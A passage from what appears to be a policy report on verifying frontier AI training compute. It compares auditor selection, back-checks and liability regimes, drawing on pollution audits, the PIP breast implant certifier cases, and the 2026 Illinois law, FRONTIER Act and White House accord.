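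South Korea has had its regulator appoint some companies' financial auditors, with mixed results. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found no improvement in audit quality when the regulator picked the auditor. Under a system introduced in 2019, a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator then appoints one for three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, associate this system with better reporting, judged mainly by how much companies smooth their profits from year to year. But an appointed auditor is usually new to the company, so the improvement might come from the change of auditor rather than from the regulator making the choice.

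Korean companies still pay the auditor that the regulator appoints, and complain about the fees. Average audit fees for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won within five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. New minimum audit hours explain part of the increase. But a company that can't refuse its auditor also has little power to negotiate, a problem the Gujarat trial avoided by setting a fixed fee.

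Carbon offsets, the credits that companies buy voluntarily, have prompted similar proposals. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) recommends picking auditors at random from a qualified pool. It cites a study of 95 projects with overstated benefits. Of the active auditors approved by Verra, the largest registry, 64% had validated at least one of those projects. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that, out of 2,485 projects, the researchers chose ones they already knew to be bad. The objection is fair. Because of this selection, the study can't show how often auditors fail, but it does suggest that the failures were not confined to a few firms.

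### Can anyone back-check a training run?

A back-check works on a factory because a second auditor can still measure its pollution ten days later, whereas a finished training run leaves only records. If a second auditor reads the same logs as the first, the authority learns whether the first auditor read them properly, but neither auditor would detect forged logs.

A second auditor could still recount the parameters in the final checkpoint and ask the cloud provider to confirm its invoice again, but could not measure chip utilisation directly once the training run had ended.

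Auditors would therefore need to start measuring during the run. In the hypothetical 60-day run, an auditor could arrive unannounced in the second week and spend a day counting active chips and reading performance counters and power meters. A second team could do the same ten days later. The developer might have changed the workload in between, so each team should also compare its readings with the job log for the same hours. If the auditor had reported 10,000 active chips and the second team found 20,000, the difference would need an explanation.

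Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution-control equipment only on that day, but they didn't know when to expect the back-check. Surprise matters for AI audits too, because a developer with a day's notice could pause an undeclared training run.

The 20% back-check rate would also be too low for training runs. An audit team in Gujarat might handle 15 factories a year, which would give it only about a 3.5% chance of avoiding a back-check altogether. An auditor that certified two training runs a year would have a 64% chance of avoiding one. With so few runs, the authority should back-check all of them.

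Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to transfer to training runs. The Gujarat formula averaged differences over many readings and then ranked dozens of auditors. With three audit firms and a few runs, one unlucky reading could decide who got the bonus. A penalty for large unexplained differences would be more practical.

### Are there enough auditors to draw from?

Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because 42 audit firms worked there in the first year and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted to join the trial than the researchers needed. Frontier AI has far fewer audit firms. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised evaluation bodies employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI, including more than 100 technical staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR, one of the best-known non-profits, had 21 to 50 employees.

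Most of these people test how models behave, which is a different skill from reconciling chip logs with power bills. Accounting firms and data centre engineers could supply some of the missing expertise, so the pool of compute auditors might grow faster than the pool of safety evaluators.

Until it does, the result of a random draw could be predictable. If there are three accredited firms, and one has advised the developer while another has just reached its rotation limit, the developer knows in advance that the third will be its auditor. Letting firms form joint teams would help a little, and so would admitting foreign auditors, although developers and governments may object to them on security grounds.

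Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where this takes a long time. For a frontier developer, two or three consecutive runs seems a reasonable length, provided the back-checkers change each time.

Changing who pays would not remove all of the developer's influence. Evaluators currently depend on developers for access to future models, which Brundage and colleagues say puts pressure on them to soften criticism. A centrally paid auditor would face the same pressure unless the law gave it a right to access the developer's logs and site.

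### Options for choosing and paying

To copy the Gujarat trial most closely, the authority would assign auditors at random and pay them from a pool funded by a levy on developers. A levy of $100 a year per chip, about 0.3% of the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, would raise $10 million a year from the hypothetical fleet of 100,000. Charging by chip is better than charging by declared compute, which would give developers another reason to under-declare. The main objection is that a few large companies would supply most of the money and could lobby to cut the levy whenever the audits became uncomfortable. Smaller companies might also resent paying to have their rivals audited.

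Alternatively, the regulator could appoint the auditor and the developer could pay it a fixed fee directly, much as Gujarat does now. This needs no new fund. But a regulator free to choose might favour a compliant firm, or send a hostile one to a developer the government disliked. Choosing auditors by public random draw would limit this. Setting the fee is harder. A basic rate linked to the number of chips, plus a charge for extra hours like the one in EU verifiers' contracts, would probably be safer than one flat sum, provided the regulator approved the extra hours.

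Brundage and colleagues also suggest having insurers pay the auditor, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. That makes more sense for safety audits than for compute audits, because an insurer pays out when a model causes insured harm, and a run slightly over a legal cap may cause none. Insurers also compete for developers' business, so they could choose lenient auditors too. Brundage and colleagues' suggestion of payment by business customers has a similar weakness, since customers may be happy with a model trained on more compute than the law allowed.

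The least disruptive option is to add back-checks but let developers keep hiring their auditors, as companies still did after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. This could start sooner than the other options and would at least produce evidence of how often auditors were wrong. The reasoning behind the Gujarat trial suggests it would be weak unless the authority quickly removed auditors who failed, which is difficult when there are only three. For a moratorium, the levy and random draw seem worth the extra trouble, with the same pool funding a back-check of every run.

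## Certifier liability and the PIP breast implant case

If auditors had to pay for the harm a false certificate caused, they would have a reason to be careful even when the developer chose and paid them. This works only if someone can sue them and win. Thousands of women with faulty breast implants have sued the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, with very different results from one country to the next.

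### What TÜV Rheinland checked

To sell silicone implants in the EU, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed approval from a notified body, a certifier designated by an EU government. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation.

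*The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, explains that TÜV had to inspect the quality system, examine the implant's design file, and keep checking that PIP followed its own procedures. TÜV never tested an implant. The law allowed surprise visits but did not require them. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of which TÜV announced. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counts 13 checks between 1997 and 2010.

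According to the criminal investigation, PIP filled many of its implants from October 2002 with a cheap unapproved silicone instead of the approved gel from its supplier, NuSil. Staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's database, and they hid the gel when they heard an audit was coming.

PIP did not falsify its records of the approved gel, and these should have exposed the deception. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP also forged invoices to make its purchases of approved gel look normal. The French court found no such falsification, and its account is probably more reliable because it draws on the criminal investigation.

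TÜV's auditors visited PIP's purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. According to TÜV, their job was to check by sampling that PIP ordered, received and stored its materials as the quality system required. They did not compare the amount of gel with the number of implants.

An auditor of training runs could make the same mistake by checking that engineers follow the logging procedure without checking that the totals add up. For example, a developer might declare far fewer chip-hours than the model's token count would have required, which is much like having twenty thousand implants with no matching supply of gel.

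TÜV issued its last certificate for the implant's design in May 2009. The French health agency received information about possible problems that year, and in March 2010 it inspected the factory and found the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court eventually convicted its managers of fraud.

### Schmitt and the German claims

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. The first German court rejected her claim partly because she could not show that her implants contained the industrial silicone. PIP had used it in only some implants, and a woman could find out whether hers contained it only by having them taken out and tested.

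Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what certifiers had to do. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) found no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence of a problem must take all the steps necessary to deal with it. The court also held that the certifier's role is to protect patients, though whether patients could claim damages depended on national law.

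Verbruggen and van Leeuwen call the second part artificial, because it gives certifiers an obligation to protect patients without giving patients a matching right under EU law. They also ask how a certifier that announces its visits would come across evidence of fraud. That seems the more serious problem for an audit regime, because if the duty to investigate begins only with a warning sign, a certifier that looks at less will have fewer duties.

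In June 2017, the German court ruled against Schmitt. Nothing she had submitted showed that TÜV knew, or should have known, about the fraud before she received her implants. The last German claim failed in September 2023, according to EuropaWire (2023). TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also dismissed claims.

### The French courts find fault

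French courts have changed position on TÜV's liability several times. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to about 1,600 women and awarded each an interim payment of roughly €3,000. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015) reports that TÜV had paid €5.8 million by the time an appeal court cleared it in July 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. A government answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, explains that the appeal judges should have asked whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the shortage of gel.

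A second, much larger case also began in Toulon. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) upheld TÜV's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified.

In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault. It accepted that a certifier has to investigate further only when there is a warning sign, but agreed with the appeal court that the missing purchases were one. A surprise visit would have exposed the gel, and one question to the supplier would have confirmed the problem.

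TÜV had argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, separate one type of implant from the rest, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It also said that between 2002 and 2007 the implants ruptured no more often than other manufacturers' did. These are fair points about a small shortfall, which stock could easily explain, but they are much less convincing about a full year without any orders for the gel.

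The Cour de cassation nevertheless cancelled the order to pay damages. The appeal judges had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, although they had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The case went to the appeal court in Lyon to decide what TÜV owed and to whom. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that criminal courts had found TÜV to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and that the Lyon court's rulings could be appealed again.

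A ruling in early 2023 awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In another case, a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British, and TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal (Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*). The average award was about the same in both cases.

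If all 13,456 women in the large case received the average amount from the 2023 ruling, the total would be about €223 million. TÜV Rheinland's *2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports group revenue of €2.98 billion, so the company could probably pay that amount, but a newly founded compute auditor could not.

While the PIP litigation was still under way, the EU adopted a 2017 regulation on medical devices that requires surprise audits at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, the certifier must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products. A compute law could do the same from the start by listing the comparisons an auditor has to make, such as billed chip-hours against logged jobs. Auditors would then know what they had to check, and there would be less dispute afterwards about whether they should have acted on warning signs.

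### Why courts protect accountants from outsiders

PIP's patients sought compensation for physical and psychological harm. People who rely on false financial accounts usually lose only money, and common-law courts have been much more reluctant to let them sue an auditor for negligence.

The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 signed copies. It knew that Stern would show the copies to lenders, but not which lenders. Ultramares relied on a copy when it lent Stern money, and Stern turned out to be insolvent.

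Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable to Ultramares for negligence. He wrote that a single slip could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Their fee reflected one engagement for one client, and they could not know how many strangers might lend money in reliance on their audit. But Cardozo allowed a fraud claim to proceed, and said that a jury could infer fraud from very gross negligence.

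The British House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* in 1990, for a somewhat different reason. Caparo had bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, and then taken it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, and Caparo said they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The Lords held that the auditor had no duty to protect Caparo from a bad purchase, because the law requires audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise their managers, not to help people decide which shares to buy.

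After *Caparo*, an outsider generally has to show that the auditor knew its report would go to them, or to a small group that included them, for a particular kind of decision. Many American states apply a comparable test. California's Supreme Court adopted one in *Bily v. Arthur Young* in 1992, reasoning that lenders and investors can protect themselves by doing their own checks or paying for a guarantee. That reason for limiting liability doesn't apply to patients, who can't test an implant before the operation, or to the public, who can't inspect a data centre.

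US securities law gives investors more help. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue the auditor who certified the accounts in the offering documents. They don't have to prove negligence, and usually don't have to prove that they read the accounts. The auditor avoids liability if it shows that it made a reasonable investigation. Damages can't exceed the price at which the company offered the shares.

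Far more people could sue over ordinary trading in existing shares, and the damages could be enormous. The Supreme Court therefore ruled in 1976 that investors suing under the main anti-fraud rule have to prove more than negligence. In practice, they have to show that the auditor meant to deceive them or was extremely reckless.

### Whether liability makes auditors careful

The case for liability is that auditors know best which tests they have skipped. An inspector sees only the auditor's file, and a client may prefer not to know about them, but an auditor that has to pay damages for a false certificate has a reason to run the extra test unprompted. Liability also gives victims someone to collect from when the main wrongdoer has no money left, as in PIP's case.

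One objection is that the losses may be too large to insure. Insurers can price claims that arrive often and in moderate sizes. A false compute certificate might lead to no claims for years and then, if an unlawful model contributed to a disaster, to claims larger than the whole audit industry could pay. Once a loss is large enough to bankrupt a firm, the firm has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets.

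Auditors worried about lawsuits might also certify less precise figures. In the constructed audit, the cloud invoice alone supported any total from 2.1 × 10^25 to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor could safely certify only that range, but this would be of little use to an authority enforcing a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the cap falls inside the range. Refusing to sign would be better, provided the law treated an uncertified run as unlawful.

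Some firms might leave the market or never enter it. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, went bankrupt in 1990 because of lawsuits. Established accounting firms have the money to pay damages, but they could decide that a handful of AI audits a year isn't worth the risk to the rest of their business. The work would then go to small firms that have little to lose, so the threat of damages would affect them least.

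### Caps, shares, insurance and safe harbours

Legislators can limit liability without abolishing it, for example by capping it. Germany has capped auditors' liability for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company at €16 million since 2021, but does not cap it for gross negligence. A cap makes insurance affordable, but if it is too low, a large firm can treat it as a cost of doing business. A cap for compute auditors should therefore probably rise with the size of the firm or the training run.

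Proportionate liability makes an auditor pay only for its own share of the blame. Suppose a court puts the loss at $500 million and finds the developer 80% responsible and the auditor 20%. If the developer is bankrupt, the auditor could have to pay the full amount under the older rule of joint liability. Under proportionate liability it would pay $100 million, and the victims would not recover the other $400 million. Since 1995, US law has applied proportionate liability to most securities claims, except against defendants who knowingly broke the law. The same exception would make sense for auditors who certify training run declarations.

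An accreditation body could require auditors to carry insurance. The EU's AI Act already requires this of notified bodies that assess high-risk AI systems, as the old medical devices directive did of certifiers like TÜV. But requiring insurance doesn't guarantee that anyone can claim on it. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain that in *Schmitt*, the Court of Justice found that the duty to insure gave patients no right to compensation. A compute law should therefore state who can claim.

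A safe harbour protects auditors from lawsuits if they do what the law specifies. American auditors who report a client's suspected illegal acts to the SEC under a 1995 law can't be sued privately for what they write in that report. Compute auditors would need the same protection, because a developer accused of hiding a run could otherwise threaten to sue for the cost of the resulting delay.

A safe harbour for auditors who follow a standard procedure is riskier. TÜV argued that it had followed the professional standards for certifiers, which it read as requiring checks on quantities of gel only if there was already a sign of trouble. The value of a safe harbour would depend on how thorough the procedure was, and developers would soon learn what it left out.

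### Who could sue over a false compute certificate

Suppose the developer in the example declared 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, below the legal cap of 5 × 10^25, but had trained in 8 bits, so its true total was 8.3 × 10^25. If the auditor certified the declared figure without opening the training configuration, several parties might want to sue.

| Possible claimant | Loss | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The authority | Cost of the investigation | Little measurable loss |
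| A rival that obeyed the cap | Lost customers | The auditor did not write the certificate for it |
| A person the model harmed | Injury or lost money | Showing that an honest audit would have prevented the harm |
| The developer's shareholders | Fall in the share price after a fine | The certificate was for the authority, not for investors |

The authority has the best legal position. The auditor knew that the certificate would go to the authority and which decision depended on it, so the authority could meet even the strict tests in *Ultramares* and *Caparo*. It could also prove reliance by showing that it approved the model because of the certificate. It would struggle to prove much financial loss, but the law could set in advance a fixed sum that the auditor would owe.

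An injured person may struggle to prove that the audit led to the harm. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers with an AI model and a patient suffered lasting harm, the patient would have to show that the criminals used this particular model, that the authority would have blocked it after an honest audit, and that the criminals couldn't have done the same with a lawful model. The last point may be impossible to prove if rival models are nearly as capable. Thousands of PIP claimants failed even to show which implant they had, which is much simpler to prove.

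The patient may have a stronger claim against the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove the manufacturer was negligent. The directive does not impose this strict liability on an outside auditor who only certified the training run.

### Penalties for skipped tests

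A regulator can punish an auditor without proving that anyone suffered a loss, and can act before a false certificate does any harm. To illustrate why this matters, suppose that a thorough set of tests adds $300,000 to the cost of an audit and would catch any cheating. One client in 50 cheats, and if the auditor skips the tests on that client, there is a 25% chance that someone later discovers the false certificate.

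An auditor that skips the tests then has a 0.5% chance of getting caught. Damages would have to exceed $60 million to outweigh the $300,000 it saves. A firm with $10 million in assets can't lose more than $10 million, so its expected loss is $50,000, and a purely self-interested firm would skip the tests.

Now suppose the regulator reviews every audit file and has an 80% chance of noticing a missing test, whether or not the client cheated. A fine of a little over $375,000 would be enough, and a small firm could pay it. Such a fine works only for tests that the law spells out, and an auditor could still carry out a required test badly. The regulator would therefore need the back-checks of results as well as fines for skipped tests.

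The threat of losing accreditation would deter a specialist firm more than a fine of that size, because the loss would end the firm's business. But an authority with few accredited firms would be slow to withdraw accreditation. Suspending the partner who signed the certificate would be easier, and would still be a serious penalty for that person.

Lawsuits would still have some use, because a regulator may be slow to expose a failure by an auditor it accredited. They can also uncover documents that the regulator never asked for. A reasonable compromise would let anyone injured by the model sue for uncapped damages if an auditor knowingly or recklessly certified a false figure, and leave ordinary carelessness to the regulator. That wouldn't help a patient who can't prove causation, so a law meant to compensate victims reliably would also need a fund that developers paid into before training.

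## The Illinois audit law and the federal proposals of 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law applies only above a compute threshold, but it does not make anyone responsible for checking developers' compute figures. A bill in Congress and a White House agreement with six companies also provide for auditors, but neither assigns this task.

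### Which developers Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

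The Act's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In the constructed audit, the main run and the reinforcement learning come to 4.95 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the threshold. The Act doesn't mention synthetic data, abandoned attempts or teacher models. If it counted them as broadly as Casper and colleagues propose, the total would be 1.045 × 10^26 FLOP and the Act would cover the model.

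Later training counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model can cross it after release. If a developer trains a model with 9.2 × 10^25 operations and then uses 1.1 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning over the following year, the total reaches 1.03 × 10^26. Developers therefore have to keep a running count for each model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model would also need the original developer's count, which the Act doesn't require anyone to publish.

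The revenue test leaves out start-ups that have raised billions from investors but sold very little. They would have to publish a short report when they release a model above the threshold, but they wouldn't need an auditor. The test may be a sensible way to spare small firms the cost of an audit, but it would be a bad rule for a moratorium, because a prohibited run matters even if the company has no customers.

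### Whether the auditor has to test the compute figure

The auditor checks compliance only with section 10 of the Act, which is mostly about the developer's "frontier AI framework", its written procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

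The 10^26 figure is in the definitions in section 5. Section 10 doesn't require a developer to state how much compute it used. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts but doesn't require the amount of compute either.

Each developer therefore decides for itself whether the law applies. If a company wrongly puts its largest model at 9.8 × 10^25 operations, it doesn't hire an auditor, so no auditor sees the logs that would show the mistake.

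A developer that already accepts it is covered has to apply its framework to all its frontier models and produce a transparency report for each new one, so an auditor could reasonably ask how it decided which models were above the threshold. In the running-count example, a developer that forgot to count the reinforcement learning would leave the model off its list, and an auditor who recalculated the total would notice. But an auditor could also accept the developer's list without recalculating and still produce a report with everything the Act requires. Any sign of that choice would appear only in the description of the audit's methods.

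The Illinois threshold is ten times the EU's, which makes undeclared runs easier to find. At the speed and utilisation in the constructed example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 7.9% of the hypothetical fleet's annual chip-hours. A run that size couldn't be hidden in the unexplained 5%, but it could be hidden in the much larger "research" category. For a developer with a million chips, the same run would be only 0.8% of the total, small enough to be hidden in an unexplained 5%.

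### Competence and independence

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act doesn't specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate this competence. It has no accreditation scheme, and it gives neither the attorney general nor the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the law, the power to approve or reject an auditor. Since AI auditing has no agreed standard yet, a developer can choose among firms that have very different ideas of what an audit is.

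The competence test also measures the wrong skills for certifying compute. A firm that tests models for dangerous behaviour would pass easily, while one that knows how to reconcile scheduler logs with power bills might have to bring in a safety expert to qualify.

A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It doesn't list banned services, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does, or require rotation of firms or partners. The auditor must report its procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any such conflicts that the people who did the work had.

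The developer pays the auditor but can't make any payment, or its amount, depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report. The developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, which probably puts more pressure on the auditor than a bonus would.

### What the auditor may see and keep

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it published under the Act. Because the audit is about section 10, a developer could argue that cloud invoices and performance logs aren't necessary. The Act has no procedure for settling such a dispute. It also refers only to materials, so a right to question engineers or inspect a data centre would have to come from the contract.

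To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing materials, and require the review to take place on its premises. Some of these restrictions are reasonable, since a leak of training details could be very harmful. But restrictions that are workable for reading a safety policy would make a compute audit almost impossible, because the auditor can't add up millions of log entries, recalculate hashes and compare the results with outside invoices from memory.

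On-site review would be workable if the auditor could run its own software there and leave its working files in a sealed store, but the Act doesn't require this. It also doesn't require the auditor to keep working papers, so an official who doubted a report two years later might have nothing to examine. If the state holds working papers, the Act exempts them from freedom of information requests, but no clause lets the state demand them.

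### The report and the penalties

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and explain any material deviations and how to fix them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, name the people who took part, and describe the methods and the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The report resembles an attestation, but the Act doesn't specify whether it requires reasonable or limited assurance, and it doesn't define "substantially" or "material". Two honest auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and certify the same conclusion.

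The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The agency and the attorney general can ask to see the report, but the clause that allows this also permits redactions. Another clause exempts "any unredacted version" in their possession from disclosure, so the legislature may have expected them to get one. A compute figure would be an obvious candidate for redaction as a trade secret, so an authority enforcing a compute cap would need an unambiguous right to see it.

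A developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act.

None of the Act's penalties applies to an auditor, even for a careless or dishonest report, and there is no accreditation to withdraw. Anyone harmed would have to rely on ordinary negligence or fraud law, and would face the difficulties that lenders met in *Ultramares*.

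Whistleblowers could make up for some of these weaknesses. The Act protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, when they report a violation. The engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster would be the first to notice an unrecorded run, but may not be covered. Illinois's general whistleblower law still applies to employees the Act does not cover.

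### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

A federal bill from July 2026 proposes a more elaborate system. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists it as H.R. 9925 and records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. In early September the page showed no further action. By the end of September, Congress was at an impasse on AI and President Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

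The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as Illinois and provides for two kinds of outside check. The first is an annual compliance audit, required in nearly the same words as in the Illinois clause. It applies to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. That would cover some of the well-funded start-ups that the Illinois law does not. Spending is also easier to verify than compute, because accountants already examine most of it.

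The second check would apply to the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The compliance auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework.

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan of its methods, staff and subcontractors to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to find the organisation independent of the AI industry and its plan adequate. Rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding would follow within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The developer would still choose its verifier, but only from licensed organisations.

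The bill gives these verifiers better access than the Illinois law does. The developer must give them access to records, staff and systems as well as documents, and any security restrictions it imposes must be narrowly tailored. If the developer materially limits the verifier's access, the report must describe the limit. This rule would be worth copying for audits of compute declarations, because readers could then see if the auditor never got the performance logs.

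Reports would be due at least every six months and would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore couldn't hold back a bad report or negotiate its wording after seeing it, though it might try to influence the verifier earlier. Both sides would keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years. If a developer redacted too much from the public version, the Under Secretary could review the redactions.

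The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is the closest any of the American schemes comes to a back-check. But the assessment is optional, and the bill doesn't require a different organisation to carry it out. A verifier repeating its own work would have strong reason to reach the same answer.

### When a verifier loses its licence

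The licensing rules would require the Under Secretary to revoke an organisation's licence on certain findings, including that a model it verified has failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The organisation could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

This is attractive because it judges verifiers by results as well as paperwork, which PCAOB inspections mostly can't do. But a verifier could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness in every report, which would make the important warnings hard to find. An official with only two or three licensed organisations might also hesitate to make the finding.

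A similar rule would be easier to apply to compute. Under the bill, risk is "acceptable" when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and experts could argue about that for years. If the logs survive, an auditor can determine whether a run used 4.1 × 10^25 or 8.3 × 10^25 operations.

The bill would give one official, the Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, the power to license verifiers, revoke their licences and raise the compute threshold. The recent history of the PCAOB is some reason to worry about one person having that much control. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, to report each year on the number of verifiers, their independence and whether they could meet demand, which would at least make a decline visible.

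### Immunity from lawsuits

A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from the federal law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs, under which even recklessness isn't enough.

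A verifier that met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's rules would be protected from liability. So if the rules didn't require it to compare two sets of records, it couldn't be held liable for failing to do so. TÜV Rheinland made much the same argument about its duties in the PIP case, and the French courts rejected it.

The case for immunity is that such losses may be uninsurable, so without protection there might be no verifiers. That is a weak reason to protect a verifier that recklessly signed a report it hadn't checked.

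With lawsuits mostly ruled out, enforcement depends more on official penalties. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. A dishonest verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. Developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so refusing to hire a verifier for a year could lead to $365 million in fines. Under the Illinois law, the fine for a first such refusal would be at most $1 million.

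If a verifier wrongly certified that a training run stayed under a compute cap, and no catastrophe followed, the immunity wouldn't stop an authority or a rival from trying to sue. The bill doesn't require verifiers to certify compute, though. Like the Illinois Act, it puts the compute threshold in its definitions and leaves developers to count their own compute.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would amount to a small moratorium on one developer. Someone would then have to confirm that training had stopped on both the developer's own chips and any it rented. The verifier would be the natural choice because it would already have access to the developer's systems, but it ordinarily assesses risk management and might never have examined the job logs.

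### The White House accord

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the accord of 29 September 2026, is the least detailed of the three schemes. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX. According to Duball, its four points cover internal controls, the staff who oversee them, outside assessment and review by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

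The companies set dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to set up an in-house team and hire an outside auditor to "monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that monitor their models' alignment and keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

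Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is odd because an auditor needs criteria. Each auditor might then help write the standards it later applies, which would be close to designing a client's accounts and then auditing them. A more generous reading is that early hiring gives auditors time to object to weak standards.

"Monitor model safety" also describes work that continues indefinitely, whereas an audit ends in a conclusion about a stated period or claim. The published commitments do not specify necessary details, including who qualifies as an external auditor, what the auditor may see and who receives its findings. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Clayton used to run the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, so he knows how detailed the rules for financial auditors are.

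Nothing in the reported commitments concerns training compute. A company could keep every promise in the accord and never show its auditor a chip-hour.

### How the schemes compare

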